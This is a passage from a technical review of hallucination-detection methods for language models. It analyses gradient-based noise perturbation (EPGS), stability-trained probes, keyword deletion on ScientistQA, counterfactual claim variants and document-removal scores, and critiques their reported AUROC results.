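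Liew and colleagues base their hypothesis on the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the model's weights, with confident answers at low points. They propose that a fact learned in many contexts sits in a wide, flat basin, because many weights support it and small changes to them raise the loss only slightly. A persistent hallucination would sit in a narrow, steep basin, because the model memorised it from sparse or noisy patterns. Errors that vary from sample to sample would lie in unstable regions outside any basin.

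With a single weight w, a basin might have the loss ½λw², where λ is its curvature. The gradient, or slope, is λw, which is zero at the bottom whatever the curvature. At w = 0.1, the gradient is 0.1 if λ is 1, and 1 if λ is 10, so a small push reveals a difference in curvature that the gradient at the bottom does not. In a real model, a huge matrix called the Hessian, H, describes the curvature. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply.

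Computing the Hessian of a large model is expensive, so Liew and colleagues argue that noise in the input can stand in for a change in the weights. Noise in the embeddings changes the activations that enter the last block (another word for layer) from h to h + Δh. A weight matrix W in that block then outputs W(h + Δh). The clean activations would give the same output if the weights changed by

ΔW = W Δh hᵀ / ‖h‖²

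which can be checked by multiplying ΔW by h. If ν is this change in the weights and the gradient was zero before it, the gradient afterwards is approximately Hν. Its length is therefore at most about λ_max‖ν‖. A large gradient after a small push would imply sharp curvature.

The method is called Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), and it works as follows:

1. The model answers the question, and a smaller model picks out the main name in the answer. The loss covers only that name, because words such as "was directed by" would dilute the signal.
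2. Compute g_clean, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the last block.
3. Add random noise to the question's embeddings and compute the gradient again, giving g_noisy.
4. Compute the score S = ‖g_clean‖ × (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy)), and flag the answer if it is high.

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, so S is high when the clean gradient is large and noise changes its direction a lot.

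In one of Liew and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B answered "oracle" instead of "ceefax" to a question about the world's first teletext service, and the answer scored 87.3. The correct answer "troposphere", to a question about the lowest level of the atmosphere, scored 19.5. The highest score among the published examples, 102.4, was for the answer "GED" to a question about the certificate people often earn after graduating from high school. The reference answer to that question, "elementary school education certificate", is not really correct either.

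EPGS had the highest AUROC of seven methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. It scored 0.69–0.83 on three sets of factual questions and 0.89–0.97 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. These results count an answer as correct if a language model's embeddings of it and the reference answer are similar enough. When Liew and colleagues used word overlap instead, EPGS came first in only six of the 12 combinations.

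They attribute the change to correct paraphrases that share few words with the reference. That explanation is less convincing for SVAMP, where the answers are numbers and word overlap, though a crude rule, can distinguish one number from another. With Llama-2-7B, the AUROC of EPGS on SVAMP fell from 0.895 to 0.819 under the new labels, while that of semantic entropy rose from 0.784 to 0.852.

To test stubborn errors, Liew and colleagues drew five answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept only the questions whose answers largely agreed in meaning. The table gives the AUROCs on this subset.

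| Model and dataset | EPGS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 (semantic entropy) |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.622 (token entropy) |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.675 (asking the model) |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.695 (semantic entropy, text only) |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.664 (token entropy) |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.761 (semantic entropy, text only) |

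EPGS came first every time, but its margin was large only on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Elsewhere the margin was between 0.005 and 0.027.

The semantic entropy figures also show that the errors were less consistent than their name suggests. If all five answers had agreed every time, the text-only version would have given every question the same score, and its AUROC would have been 0.5. Its AUROC on Natural Questions was 0.761, so a good deal of disagreement remained. Under Tan and colleagues' stricter definition of a self-consistent error, semantic entropy did no better than guessing. EPGS might also do worse on errors that meet that definition.

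### Whether the score measures curvature

The bound on the gradient assumes that the clean gradient is zero. The score has the length of that gradient as a factor, so every answer would score zero if the assumption were true. The bound also limits the length of the noisy gradient, which doesn't affect the score because the cosine depends only on direction. The bound gives a reason to look at gradients, but it doesn't justify this formula.

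There is also little reason to expect a zero gradient. Training lowers the average loss over a vast amount of text, and it needn't leave the model at a minimum of the loss for any one question and answer. For a one-token answer with probability p, the gradient at the output is proportional to 1 − p, so it is ten times as large at 90% as at 99%. As p approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero, but so does the curvature. With one alternative answer, the curvature at the output is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. The zero-gradient assumption is therefore most accurate when p is close to 1, where the loss looks flat around both facts and errors.

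Much of the signal may therefore come from the clean gradient, before any noise is added. Liew and colleagues compute this gradient's length for every answer but never test it as a score on its own.

Their results for different amounts of noise make the omission more serious. The default noise is small for each number in an embedding, but an embedding has thousands of numbers. In total, the noise vector is about 8 times as long as the original embedding in Llama-2-7B, 14 times in Llama-3-8B and 47 times in Mistral-7B. Noise that large is closer to removing the question than to disturbing it, and approximations that hold for small changes no longer apply.

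The amount of noise hardly seems to matter. Across a thousandfold range, the AUROC for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA stayed between 0.797 and 0.813. Liew and colleagues conclude that the steep basins are large enough to dominate the landscape even under heavy noise. A simpler explanation is that heavy noise makes the noisy gradient almost unrelated to the clean one for every question. In that case, the cosine is always near zero, S is close to ‖g_clean‖, and the noise contributes nothing to the ranking.

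Liew and colleagues reported variation of less than 2%, but with Llama-2-7B on SQuAD the AUROC ranged from 0.692 to 0.798, and the default noise gave the lowest of the four values.

Trivial additions to the prompt often worked about as well as noise. With Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, adding "I just drank a coffee." gave an AUROC of 0.760, against 0.763 for noise in the embeddings. With Llama-3-8B, adding a blank space gave 0.815 against 0.813. Paraphrasing scored clearly lower than noise in five of six comparisons, including 0.699 against 0.763 with Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA. Several rows share identical figures to four decimal places, so the results are only a rough guide. Even so, the blank-space result is hard to explain as a disturbance pushing the model up the wall of a basin.

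One result is evidence that EPGS measures more than ordinary confidence. When Liew and colleagues took the gradients from the model's output head, where they are most directly related to the token probabilities, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.763 to 0.585 on TriviaQA, and on SQuAD it fell to 0.51. The last block therefore seems to contain information that the probability of the name does not. It is still unclear whether the noise helps to extract that information.

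Liew and colleagues also checked the curvature directly. They took 50 correct answers and 50 stubborn errors on TriviaQA, all with probabilities above 80%, and estimated λ_max for each with Llama-3-8B. On average, λ_max was 2.5 times as large for the errors, and its correlation with the EPGS score was 0.855. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but a modest difference in confidence could produce much the same result. The output curvature 2p(1 − p) is 0.095 at a probability of 95% and 0.039 at 98%, a ratio of 2.4. A fairer comparison would match each error with a correct answer of equal probability.

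A further objection is that a network's sharpness, measured by the curvature of its loss, can change while everything the network computes stays the same, as Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right product of the two weights is 1, the loss can be written as ½(ab − 1)². The largest curvature at the minimum is then a² + b², which is 2 if both weights are 1 but about 100 if a is 0.1 and b is 10, even though the product is 1 in both cases.

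Liew and colleagues reply that they compare answers within one frozen model, whose weights nobody rescales. This answers the worry about comparing different models but not the whole objection, because the ranking within one model also depends on how training happened to distribute the weights. If a fact depends mostly on one pair of weights and an error mostly on another, rescaling only the first pair would make the fact look sharper than the error without changing either answer. Training may reliably make facts flatter, but most of the evidence for this comes from the comparison of 100 answers.

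### Rare facts and common misconceptions

Liew and colleagues acknowledge that EPGS may flag rare facts, because a model often learns these by rote and they may lie in sharp basins. They consider this acceptable where mistakes have serious consequences, since such knowledge is brittle. A user who wants to avoid all shaky answers might agree. As a test of grounding, though, EPGS would misjudge a fact that the model learned correctly from a single document. The curvature hypothesis describes thin support, which both true and false answers can have.

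Popular misconceptions present the opposite problem. Because they recur in many contexts, the redundancy argument implies that they should lie in flat basins and escape detection. Yet EPGS had AUROCs of 0.66–0.70 on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of misconceptions. Liew and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the misconceptions are brittle memories, but nothing in the hypothesis explains why they would be brittle. Some of the signal may be ordinary doubt here too, since asking the model about its answer did almost as well as EPGS for two of the three models (0.689 against 0.699 with Llama-3-8B, and 0.647 against 0.658 with Mistral-7B).

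EPGS needs access to gradients, so it can't be used on most commercial systems. It took a little over twice as long as the entropy methods in Liew and colleagues' timings. But it needs no labelled answers, which is an advantage over the probes that did better on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors.

### Training a probe on the response to noise

Researchers who have labelled answers can train a probe to recognize suspicious responses to noise. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, treat a language model as a dynamical system in which each layer moves the activations from one point to the next. They divide the space of activations into a stable region of known facts, a stable region in which the model declines to answer, and an unstable boundary between them, where they expect most hallucinations. The scheme does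 not account for stable, confidently stated errors, which are the kind that resampling misses.

In mechanics, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls as a system returns to equilibrium, much as a marble loses energy while it settles at the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a function proves that the equilibrium is stable. Luan and colleagues borrow the idea for a probe that estimates the probability V that the model can answer correctly. It reads activations from an early, a middle and a late layer, together with the size of the perturbation, δ. Its training loss is

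L = L_BCE + λ max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

The first term is the standard classification loss, which rewards correct predictions on unperturbed activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the probe whenever its confidence rises with δ. The training perturbations include word substitutions, random extra tokens and Gaussian noise in the activations, all of gradually increasing strength.

The penalty constrains the probe and doesn't show that the language model is stable. It also applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can't by itself train the probe to distinguish them. Luan and colleagues verify that with Qwen3-4B, their probe's confidence falls smoothly from 0.80 to 0.50 as perturbations grow, while an ordinary probe's confidence fluctuates. Since they trained their probe to behave this way, this isn't independent evidence that facts are stable.

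They report detection performance as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common each class is, so scores on the two metrics are not comparable. The table gives the change in AUPRC relative to an ordinary supervised probe.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | CoQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.071 | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.076 | +0.063 | +0.006 | +0.007 |
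| Qwen3-4B | +0.050 | −0.004 | +0.007 | +0.001 |
| Falcon-7B | +0.023 | +0.008 | +0.007 | +0.003 |

The 16 changes average 0.023, and most of the benefit is on TriviaQA. On two vision-language models, where the perturbations included image noise, gains over an ordinary probe ranged from 0.006 to 0.062.

Perturbation probably doesn't explain much of this. Luan and colleagues removed one component at a time and retested on TriviaQA. Without perturbed training data, the AUPRC fell from 0.865 to 0.824 with Llama-3-8B and slightly with Llama-2-7B, but rose slightly with Qwen3-4B and Falcon-7B. Restricting the probe to a single layer lowered the AUPRC for every model, by 0.019 to 0.058. Removing the penalty lowered it by 0.030 to 0.053, so the penalty does help, but it may simply keep the probe from fitting its training data too closely, as extra constraints often do.

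The probes also did worse on new kinds of question. Luan and colleagues trained a probe for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA, which asks about less famous entities. Its AUPRC was 0.535, compared with 0.671 for a probe trained on PopQA. They did not report the same transfer test for an ordinary probe, so we can't tell from their results whether training for stability makes a probe more general.

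In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) predict the opposite, that a perturbation will shift the activations more for correct answers than for wrong ones. They argue that a correct answer depends closely on the input, so noise can obscure the evidence for it, while a hallucinated answer has little supporting evidence to lose, so its activations shift less.

That prediction is sound for perturbations that remove evidence, but sample-specific prompting uses a perturbation meant to preserve content. The language model writes an extra sentence for each question and answer, with instructions to alter the tone without contradicting anything. A small network then adjusts the sentence's embeddings. The language model processes the answer with and without the sentence, and a second trained network, the encoder, converts the middle-layer activations from each run into a vector. The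 score is one minus the cosine similarity between the two vectors, and a high score means that the answer is probably true.

Luo and colleagues train both networks on 100 labelled answers, pushing the cosine below 0.3 for correct answers and above 0.7 for wrong ones. The networks therefore learn to produce a larger shift for correct answers, and that shift need not reflect how the language model's own activations respond. If the labels were swapped in training, the same design could presumably learn the opposite rule.

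Across four datasets, the method had an average AUROC of 0.754 with Llama-3-8B, against 0.717 for a linear probe. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.727 against 0.680. The advantage comes from the trained parts. With Llama-3-8B, the average fell to 0.658 without the encoder and to 0.709 with a fixed prompt instead of the tailored one, both below the linear probe, which uses no perturbation.

The learned score transferred fairly well. After training on TriviaQA, it reached 0.739 on TydiQA, a reading comprehension dataset, compared with 0.671 for the linear probe. This suggests that comparing two versions of an answer can help a probe ignore features specific to one dataset.

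Luan and colleagues associate facts with stability, and Luo and colleagues associate them with sensitivity. Both methods improve on an ordinary probe by a few hundredths on average. If the direction of the effect mattered to the result, at least one method should have performed poorly. More likely, the networks learn whatever differences between right and wrong answers help predict the labels, and the theory about noise explains little of the improvement.

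### Meaning in pure noise

All these methods rest on the assumption that noise disturbs what a model was already computing. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) examined the case where there is no existing computation to disturb. They recorded the activations of a CLIP vision transformer, a network trained to match images with captions, on 1.3 million images of pure random noise.

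To interpret the activations, Suresh and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Although the autoencoders were trained only on activations from noise, many of their directions responded to recognisable themes in ordinary photographs. The researchers counted a direction as interpretable if the 16 photographs that activated it most had closely related labels. They then added some of these directions to the activations for neutral photographs. Some directions, particularly in the early and middle layers, passed the strictest test, which required the model to change its label to the direction's concept for all 32 photographs.

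CLIP gives similar activations to similar images, so even an arbitrary direction might select related photographs. This weakens the evidence that the model found the concepts in the noise.

In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained new autoencoders on activations from normal images and text, then scrambled the input by shuffling patches of images or short runs of words. The more finely they scrambled it, the more concepts became active, especially in the middle layers. Some of the increase could come from the autoencoders, which may need more directions to describe activations unlike any in their training. Still, if the model simply detected that the input made no sense, we'd expect fewer active concepts. Suresh and colleagues also report that the concepts a prompt activates can predict hallucinations in the model's output, so activations may help identify hallucinations even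 when nobody adds noise.

If models fill incoherent input with familiar concepts, heavy noise could make a model confabulate when it could otherwise have answered correctly. When a detector adds noise vectors 14 times as long as the question's embeddings, the model may compute an answer to something other than the question.

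## Deleting or altering words in the question or the claim

Unlike a noise vector, a deleted phrase has a meaning that a person can read. If a model changes its answer when we remove three words from a question, we know the answer depended on those words and can ask whether it should have.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows the relevant facts. In one example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with a group called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model answers Clapton. The record label fits both men, but the model may have learned a much stronger link between the label and Clapton, which would explain the error.

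### Competing associations

Tong and colleagues call a learned association that a question can activate a latent key. Each key leads to one answer, and the model's preference between two answers depends on which key the question activates more strongly. If k_S is the key for Stewart and k_C the key for Clapton, the odds are

P(Stewart | question) / P(Clapton | question) ∝ [π(k_S) / π(k_C)] × [P(question | k_S) / P(question | k_C)]

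The first ratio compares how common the two associations were in the training text. The second compares how strongly each one goes with the wording of this question.

Suppose the first ratio is 1 to 3, because the model was trained on far more text about Clapton, and treat the two sides of the formula as equal. The All-Stars clause favours Stewart by a factor of 6 and the Warner Bros. phrase favours Clapton by a factor of 3, so the evidence ratio is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. The odds are then 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, which gives Stewart a probability of 40%, and the model answers Clapton. If we delete the Warner Bros. phrase, the evidence ratio rises to 6 and the odds to 2, which gives Stewart a probability of 67%, and the model answers Stewart. If we delete the All-Stars clause instead, the odds fall to 1/9.

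Besides Bayes' rule, the formula relies on two assumptions: that each key, once active, almost always produces its own answer, and that the wording of a question favours a key in proportion to how often the two occurred together in training. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real question, so the formula is mainly useful for its predictions about deletions.

Earlier work also attributed errors to competing associations. In an example from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025), a model had to complete a sentence about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". It chose Elton John instead of Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John more likely, because he wrote songs for the film. Sun, Gai and colleagues measure the association between a phrase and an output as the natural logarithm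 of how many times more often the output appears when the phrase is in the input, so a phrase that raises the frequency of a name from 2% to 20% scores ln 10, or about 2.3. To find the phrases responsible for an error, they put pieces of the prompt into many random contexts and check which pieces keep producing it.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* introduced the latent-key model and a test set for it, ScientistQA. Each of its 2,925 questions describes two similar scientists in terms that fit both, then adds a fact that rules one out. Separate questions check whether a language model knows the deciding facts. When the prompt gave the candidates' names but not their biographies, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. Many of these errors were on questions whose facts the model could state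 correctly when asked directly.

When the model makes these errors, it has a basis for the right answer but also some basis for the wrong one, and it gives the wrong one. The errors are therefore not confabulations in the strict sense.

### The size of the effect

Tong and colleagues tested the model on Llama 3.1 8B, using ScientistQA questions whose facts Llama knew. They took keywords that matched the scientists' profiles, such as a prize or a university, and neutralised them one at a time by replacing their embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. They then measured the change in the answer margin, which is the average log probability per token of the wrong name minus that of the right name.

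Neutralising a keyword moved the margin by 0.453 on the 454 questions the model had answered wrongly and by 0.500 on the 612 it had answered correctly. (A change of 0.5 makes one name about 1.6 times as probable per token relative to the other.) Neutralising unrelated words of the same length moved it by 0.037 on the wrong answers and 0.000 on the correct ones. Keywords therefore affect correct answers at least as much as wrong ones, so a detector that flags answers that depend heavily on a few words would not find the errors.

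Each figure is the absolute value of an average of signed changes, so keywords with opposite effects partly cancel out. The typical effect of a single keyword could therefore be larger than either figure, and could differ between right and wrong answers.

Wrongly and correctly answered questions do differ in the direction of the keywords' effects. Two strong keywords pushed towards opposite answers in 19.3% of keyword pairs on wrongly answered questions and 13.7% on correctly answered ones. Tong and colleagues then chose 91 errors with a strongly opposed pair and drew ten new answers to each question, of which 37.9% gave the right name. Neutralising the keyword that favoured the wrong name raised this to 52.4%, neutralising the one that favoured the right name lowered it to 15.4%, and neutralising both gave 25.9%. Neutralising random words matched to the first keyword had no effect (38.0%).

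This is good evidence that particular words cause some errors, though the researchers picked the cases where the effect should be clearest. They also needed the right answer to identify the misleading keyword, and a detector wouldn't have that answer.

They tested the other half of the formula, the prior strength of a key, by training the models further. They invented 50 pairs of people and varied how often the training sentences linked each person to an institution. In the test prompts, both people had a link to the institution, so the institution gave no reason to choose either. With equal exposure, mentioning the institution barely affected the models' preferences. With the most unequal exposure, mentioning it shifted the margin towards the person who had appeared with it more often, by 0.064 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.232 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.564 in Ministral 3 3B. Frequency in training can therefore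 mislead a model even when the prompt contains everything it needs, but the effect varies a lot in size between models.

### Where the preference goes after a deletion

Since the size of the first effect does not identify errors, Tong and colleagues built a detector that also looks at what happens next.

1. Take the model's answer and one alternative, and compute the margin between them.
2. Divide the prompt into two-word spans, neutralise each in turn, and record how the margin changes.
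3. Delete the most influential span from the text.
4. Repeat step 2 on the shortened prompt.
5. Give the results to a classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

In an error like the Clapton example, deleting the misleading phrase should let the right association determine the answer, and the model should then depend strongly on the clue it had underweighted. If the original answer was right, the most influential phrase is usually the evidence for it, so deleting that phrase should leave the model uncertain, with no strong preference for the alternative.

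Two of their examples follow this pattern. The phrase "received an honorary doctorate" led a model to choose Peter Higgs over Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. Without the phrase, the model preferred Hawking, the right answer, by 0.33. In another question, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka by a margin of 1.63, but deleting a mention of the Canada Gairdner award cut the margin to 0.01.

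The deletion was a content-preserving perturbation for the Hawking question, which kept its deciding clue, but it removed some of the evidence from the Yamanaka question. A tester who deletes the most influential phrase doesn't know in advance which kind of test it will be, and uses the second round of measurements to try to infer this from the result. That inference should fail when the model doesn't know the answer, because the model then has no correct association to replace the one that was removed.

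### Detection results

The table gives AUROCs for answers by Llama 3.1 8B. DROP is a set of reading comprehension questions, many of which involve counting or arithmetic. MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against a text, and here it compares the support for the two candidate answers. On ScientistQA, MiniCheck had access to both scientists' full profiles.

| Detector | ScientistQA, known facts | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
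|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage deletion | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Best of three activation probes | 0.730 | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| MiniCheck, comparing both answers | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |

The drop from 0.910 to 0.794 on ScientistQA fits the theory, since the full set includes questions whose facts the model doesn't know. On known facts, the method scored 0.822 with Mistral 7B and 0.861 with Qwen2.5 7B. On GSM8K, it stayed near 0.75 with all three models, perhaps because errors in long calculations seldom depend on one phrase. MiniCheck's score of 0.987 suggests that when we have reliable evidence, checking the answer against it is better than perturbing the model.

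Tong and colleagues also trained the detector on ScientistQA, froze it, and applied it to new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The AUROC was 0.931 with Llama, 0.850 with Mistral and 0.848 with Qwen. This shows that the detector had not merely memorised facts about particular scientists. But the new questions had the same two-candidate format and covered only facts the model knew. In a harder test, they trained the detector on TriviaQA and applied it to DROP. The AUROC was then 0.709 with Llama, 0.852 with Mistral and 0.705 with Qwen.

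Deletion contributes less to these scores than the method's name implies. The classifier's 127 inputs include the activations for both candidate answers before deletion. On known ScientistQA facts with Llama, activations from the unaltered prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.894, and adding the changes caused by keywords raised it to 0.910. The gain was 0.018 with Mistral and 0.091 with Qwen. The second round of measurements, which is the distinctive part of the procedure, added only about 0.02 to the first for each model. Deletion helped more when the researchers applied the frozen classifier to the new subjects, where the gains were 0.042, 0.137 and 0.202. The response to a deletion seems to carry over to new subjects better than raw activations do.

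### Four types of error

Tong and colleagues argue that no detector does best everywhere because errors arise in different ways. They distinguish four types:

- In a knowledge-deficit error, the model doesn't know the answer and has no clear preference. This is the closest of the four to confabulation.
- In a wrong-knowledge error, the model has learned something false.
- In a context-distraction error, the model knows the answer, but the question activates a stronger competing association. The Clapton error is an example.
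- In an unstable-inference error, the model knows the answer, but several lines of reasoning are about equally likely, so the result varies between attempts.

To classify an error, they test the model's knowledge with a separate, simpler question and draw six new answers to the original one. On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, they class an error as wrong knowledge if the model gives the right answer to the simpler question a probability below 25%, and as a knowledge deficit if the probability is between 25% and 75%. Above 75%, they treat the model as knowing the answer and class the error as context distraction if at least five of the six new answers are wrong, or as unstable inference if two to four are.

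| Type of error | Detector suited to it | ScientistQA, known facts | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | Resampling, activation probes | 14.6% | 43.0% | 37.4% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Wrong knowledge | Outside evidence | 0% | 5.4% | 47.6% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Context distraction | Deletion | 57.0% | 34.7% | 11.2% | 47.1% | 57.0% |
| Unstable inference | Resampling, activation probes | 26.1% | 15.3% | 2.4% | 20.0% | 9.8% |

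(A few errors fit no type. GSM8K and DROP use different knowledge tests and cut-offs, so comparisons between benchmarks are rough.)

The scheme implies that deletion suits errors where the model had the right answer available, so even a good score on those errors would tell us little about how well deletion detects statements the model invents from nothing. For a mixture of errors, combining detectors makes sense. On GSM8K, adding SelfCheckGPT to two-stage deletion gave an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT alone in the same test.

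### The high score on TriviaQA

The results with Llama don't fit the idea that deletion works mainly on context distraction. Only 11.2% of errors on TriviaQA are of that type, yet deletion's AUROC there was 0.949, the highest of the five. On GSM8K, where 47.1% of errors are of that type, it was 0.747. The type counts come from 500 errors and the main test included 482, but that difference is far too small to explain these results.

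The way the researchers built the answer pairs may explain it better. For each TriviaQA question, they fixed a pair of candidates, the reference answer and a distractor. The model selects one, and the other is the alternative. Exactly one of the two is always right, so deciding whether the model erred is the same as deciding which candidate is the reference answer. The classifier has activations for both candidates and hundreds of labelled pairs to learn from. It may therefore be picking out the correct answer itself, which it could do without learning anything about misleading keywords.

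The classifier could also learn to recognise distractors if, for example, they tend to be less famous names or have a different form from the reference answers. One way to check would be to train it on the two answers without the question.

Several of Tong and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. On TriviaQA with Llama, the AUROC was 0.762 using only the original margin and 0.755 using only the keyword-induced changes in activations. Both are well below 0.949, so most of the detector's advantage must come from its other inputs or from the combination of inputs. In an earlier batch of Llama answers, removing all information about the alternative lowered the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.896. The signal was still strong, but the test can't rule out recognition of distractors, because the remaining answer is either a distractor or the reference.

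The questions are also unusual. Llama answered 518 of 1,000 correctly, Mistral 421 and Qwen 538, which is about what guessing between two options would give. Either the wrong options were very plausible or the questions were far harder than most trivia.

GSM8K and DROP raise a different problem because they come without alternative answers, so a language model wrote one for each response. Tong and colleagues did not use the reference answer for this, which avoids the most obvious leak. But a genuine alternative can be right only if the original answer is wrong, and it is more likely to be right in that case if a capable model wrote it. The pair of answers can therefore bring in a second model's knowledge, much as Tan and colleagues did openly with their second probe. Without the alternative, the AUROC on DROP fell from 0.919 to 0.873 with Llama and from 0.907 to 0.728 with Qwen. On GSM8K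 with Llama, it rose slightly.

The comparison within ScientistQA therefore supports the theory better than any comparison between benchmarks does. ScientistQA's pairs are all constructed the same way, and the method improves as the share of context-distraction errors rises. But questions about known facts are also easier for some other detectors. The best activation probe, for example, improves from 0.657 to 0.730.

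### Altering the claim

Another approach leaves the question alone and changes the answer. Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, has a language model write false variants of a claim and compares its confidence in the claim with its confidence in the variants. There are four kinds:

- Factual variants change a person, thing or relationship, so that Newton develops the theory of relativity.
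- Temporal variants change a date, so that the Second World War ends in 1944.
- Quantitative variants change a number, so that the human heart has three chambers.
- Logical variants break the reasoning, so that wet streets cause rain.

The sensitivity score is the average difference in confidence:

Sensitivity(s) = (1/k) Σ |Conf(s) − Conf(cᵢ)|

where s is the claim and c₁ to c_k are its variants. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in four variants. The differences are 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is 0.70. If it has a confidence of 0.6 that a little-known bridge opened in 1931, and 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 in four other years, the score is only 0.05. The model finds 1931 no more convincing than the alternatives, which suggests that it made the year up.

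A high score therefore counts in favour of a claim. That may look like the reverse of the fragility hypothesis, but these variants change the truth of the claim, and a model that knows the fact should respond to that. (Feng's model rates each variant on its own, which is different from putting a false statement in the prompt to see if the model will accept it.)

Using the absolute value is a weakness. Suppose the model wrote that the Wall fell in 1988, but its confidence is 0.1 in that claim and 0.9 in a variant that says 1989. The difference of 0.8 counts as evidence that the false claim is based on knowledge. Keeping the sign would fix this, for the same reason that direction mattered more than size in the keyword experiments. It would not help with popular misconceptions, which a model may confidently prefer to every alternative.

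Feng reports an F1 score of 0.816, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. Comparing several answers to the same question scored 0.786, SelfCheckGPT 0.774, and asking the model how confident it was 0.721. Factual variants contributed most, and without them F1 fell to 0.774.

These results are best treated as preliminary. The data consist of 100 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, 200 short factual statements and 50 known hallucinations from GPT-4. The 0.816 is for the TruthfulQA pairs, and with only 100 of them, a few answers could account for the 0.03 lead. Feng also tuned the thresholds to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA. Low sensitivity is supposed to indicate a hallucination, but four published examples of false claims that the method flagged have sensitivities of 0.64 to 0.72. The text describes one of them, about the length of the Nile,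 as a case of minimal sensitivity, but the table gives it a score of 0.72. The detector may have flagged these claims because of the variance of the confidences, which it also uses, rather than their sensitivity.

Feng's method also rewrites flagged claims in more cautious terms. The reported 24.5% reduction in hallucination scores is a drop of 0.245 points in the average, from 0.734 to 0.489, or about a third. These scores come from the detector itself, so the drop shows that it gives hedged sentences lower scores but is not evidence that they are more often true. Feng says the method also works with Claude 3 and PaLM 2 but gives no figures for them.

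### Deleting the supporting document

When a model answers from a supplied document, a researcher can remove the evidence. A sentence based on the document should then become less probable, while the probability of an invented sentence should change little.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tests this on sentences in summaries and answers. A language model, which need not be the one that wrote the text, computes the average log probability per token of each sentence twice, once with the documents and once without. The gap is the first score minus the second, and the method flags sentences with a low gap. Suppose "The trial enrolled 412 patients" scores −0.4 with the documents and −1.6 without them. The gap is 1.2, so the documents make each token about 3.3 times as probable on average. An invented sentence about side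 effects might score −1.1 with the documents and −1.2 without them, a gap of only 0.1.

Removing one passage at a time also shows which passage a sentence depends on most. Three people checked the passages this method returned for 120 supported sentences and judged that 82.5% gave at least partial support.

RAGTruth is a set of summaries and answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. On this set, the gap had an AUROC of 0.745 with a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.657 for the text's ordinary improbability. Scoring each sentence by the gap for the whole answer lowered the AUROC to 0.690, so computing the gap separately for each sentence helps. When Bouke combined the gap with other features, the method detected contradictions about as well as unsupported additions.

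Trained checkers did better. MiniCheck reached 0.831 with the full documents, and a language model asked to judge each sentence reached 0.853. The version of the gap method that uses the least computation needs about one forty-seventh as much as the judge, but it scores 0.717, and MiniCheck needs less than twice as much computation as that version. The gap's main advantage is therefore that it needs no trained checker.

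Deleting a document also shortens the prompt, which can change probabilities for reasons unrelated to evidence. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) instead swaps the documents for random ones and measures how much the model's predictions for each token change. It combines this with an estimate of how much the model relies on its own knowledge, based on how late in the network its prediction settles. It treats an answer as suspicious if the documents have little effect on the predictions and the model relies heavily on its own knowledge. Across four models, the AUROC for whole answers on RAGTruth ranged from 0.745 to 0.857. On another dataset, HalluRAG, it ranged from 0.915 to 0.990 across three models, but a simple entropy measure reached 0.910 and 0.919 with two of them.

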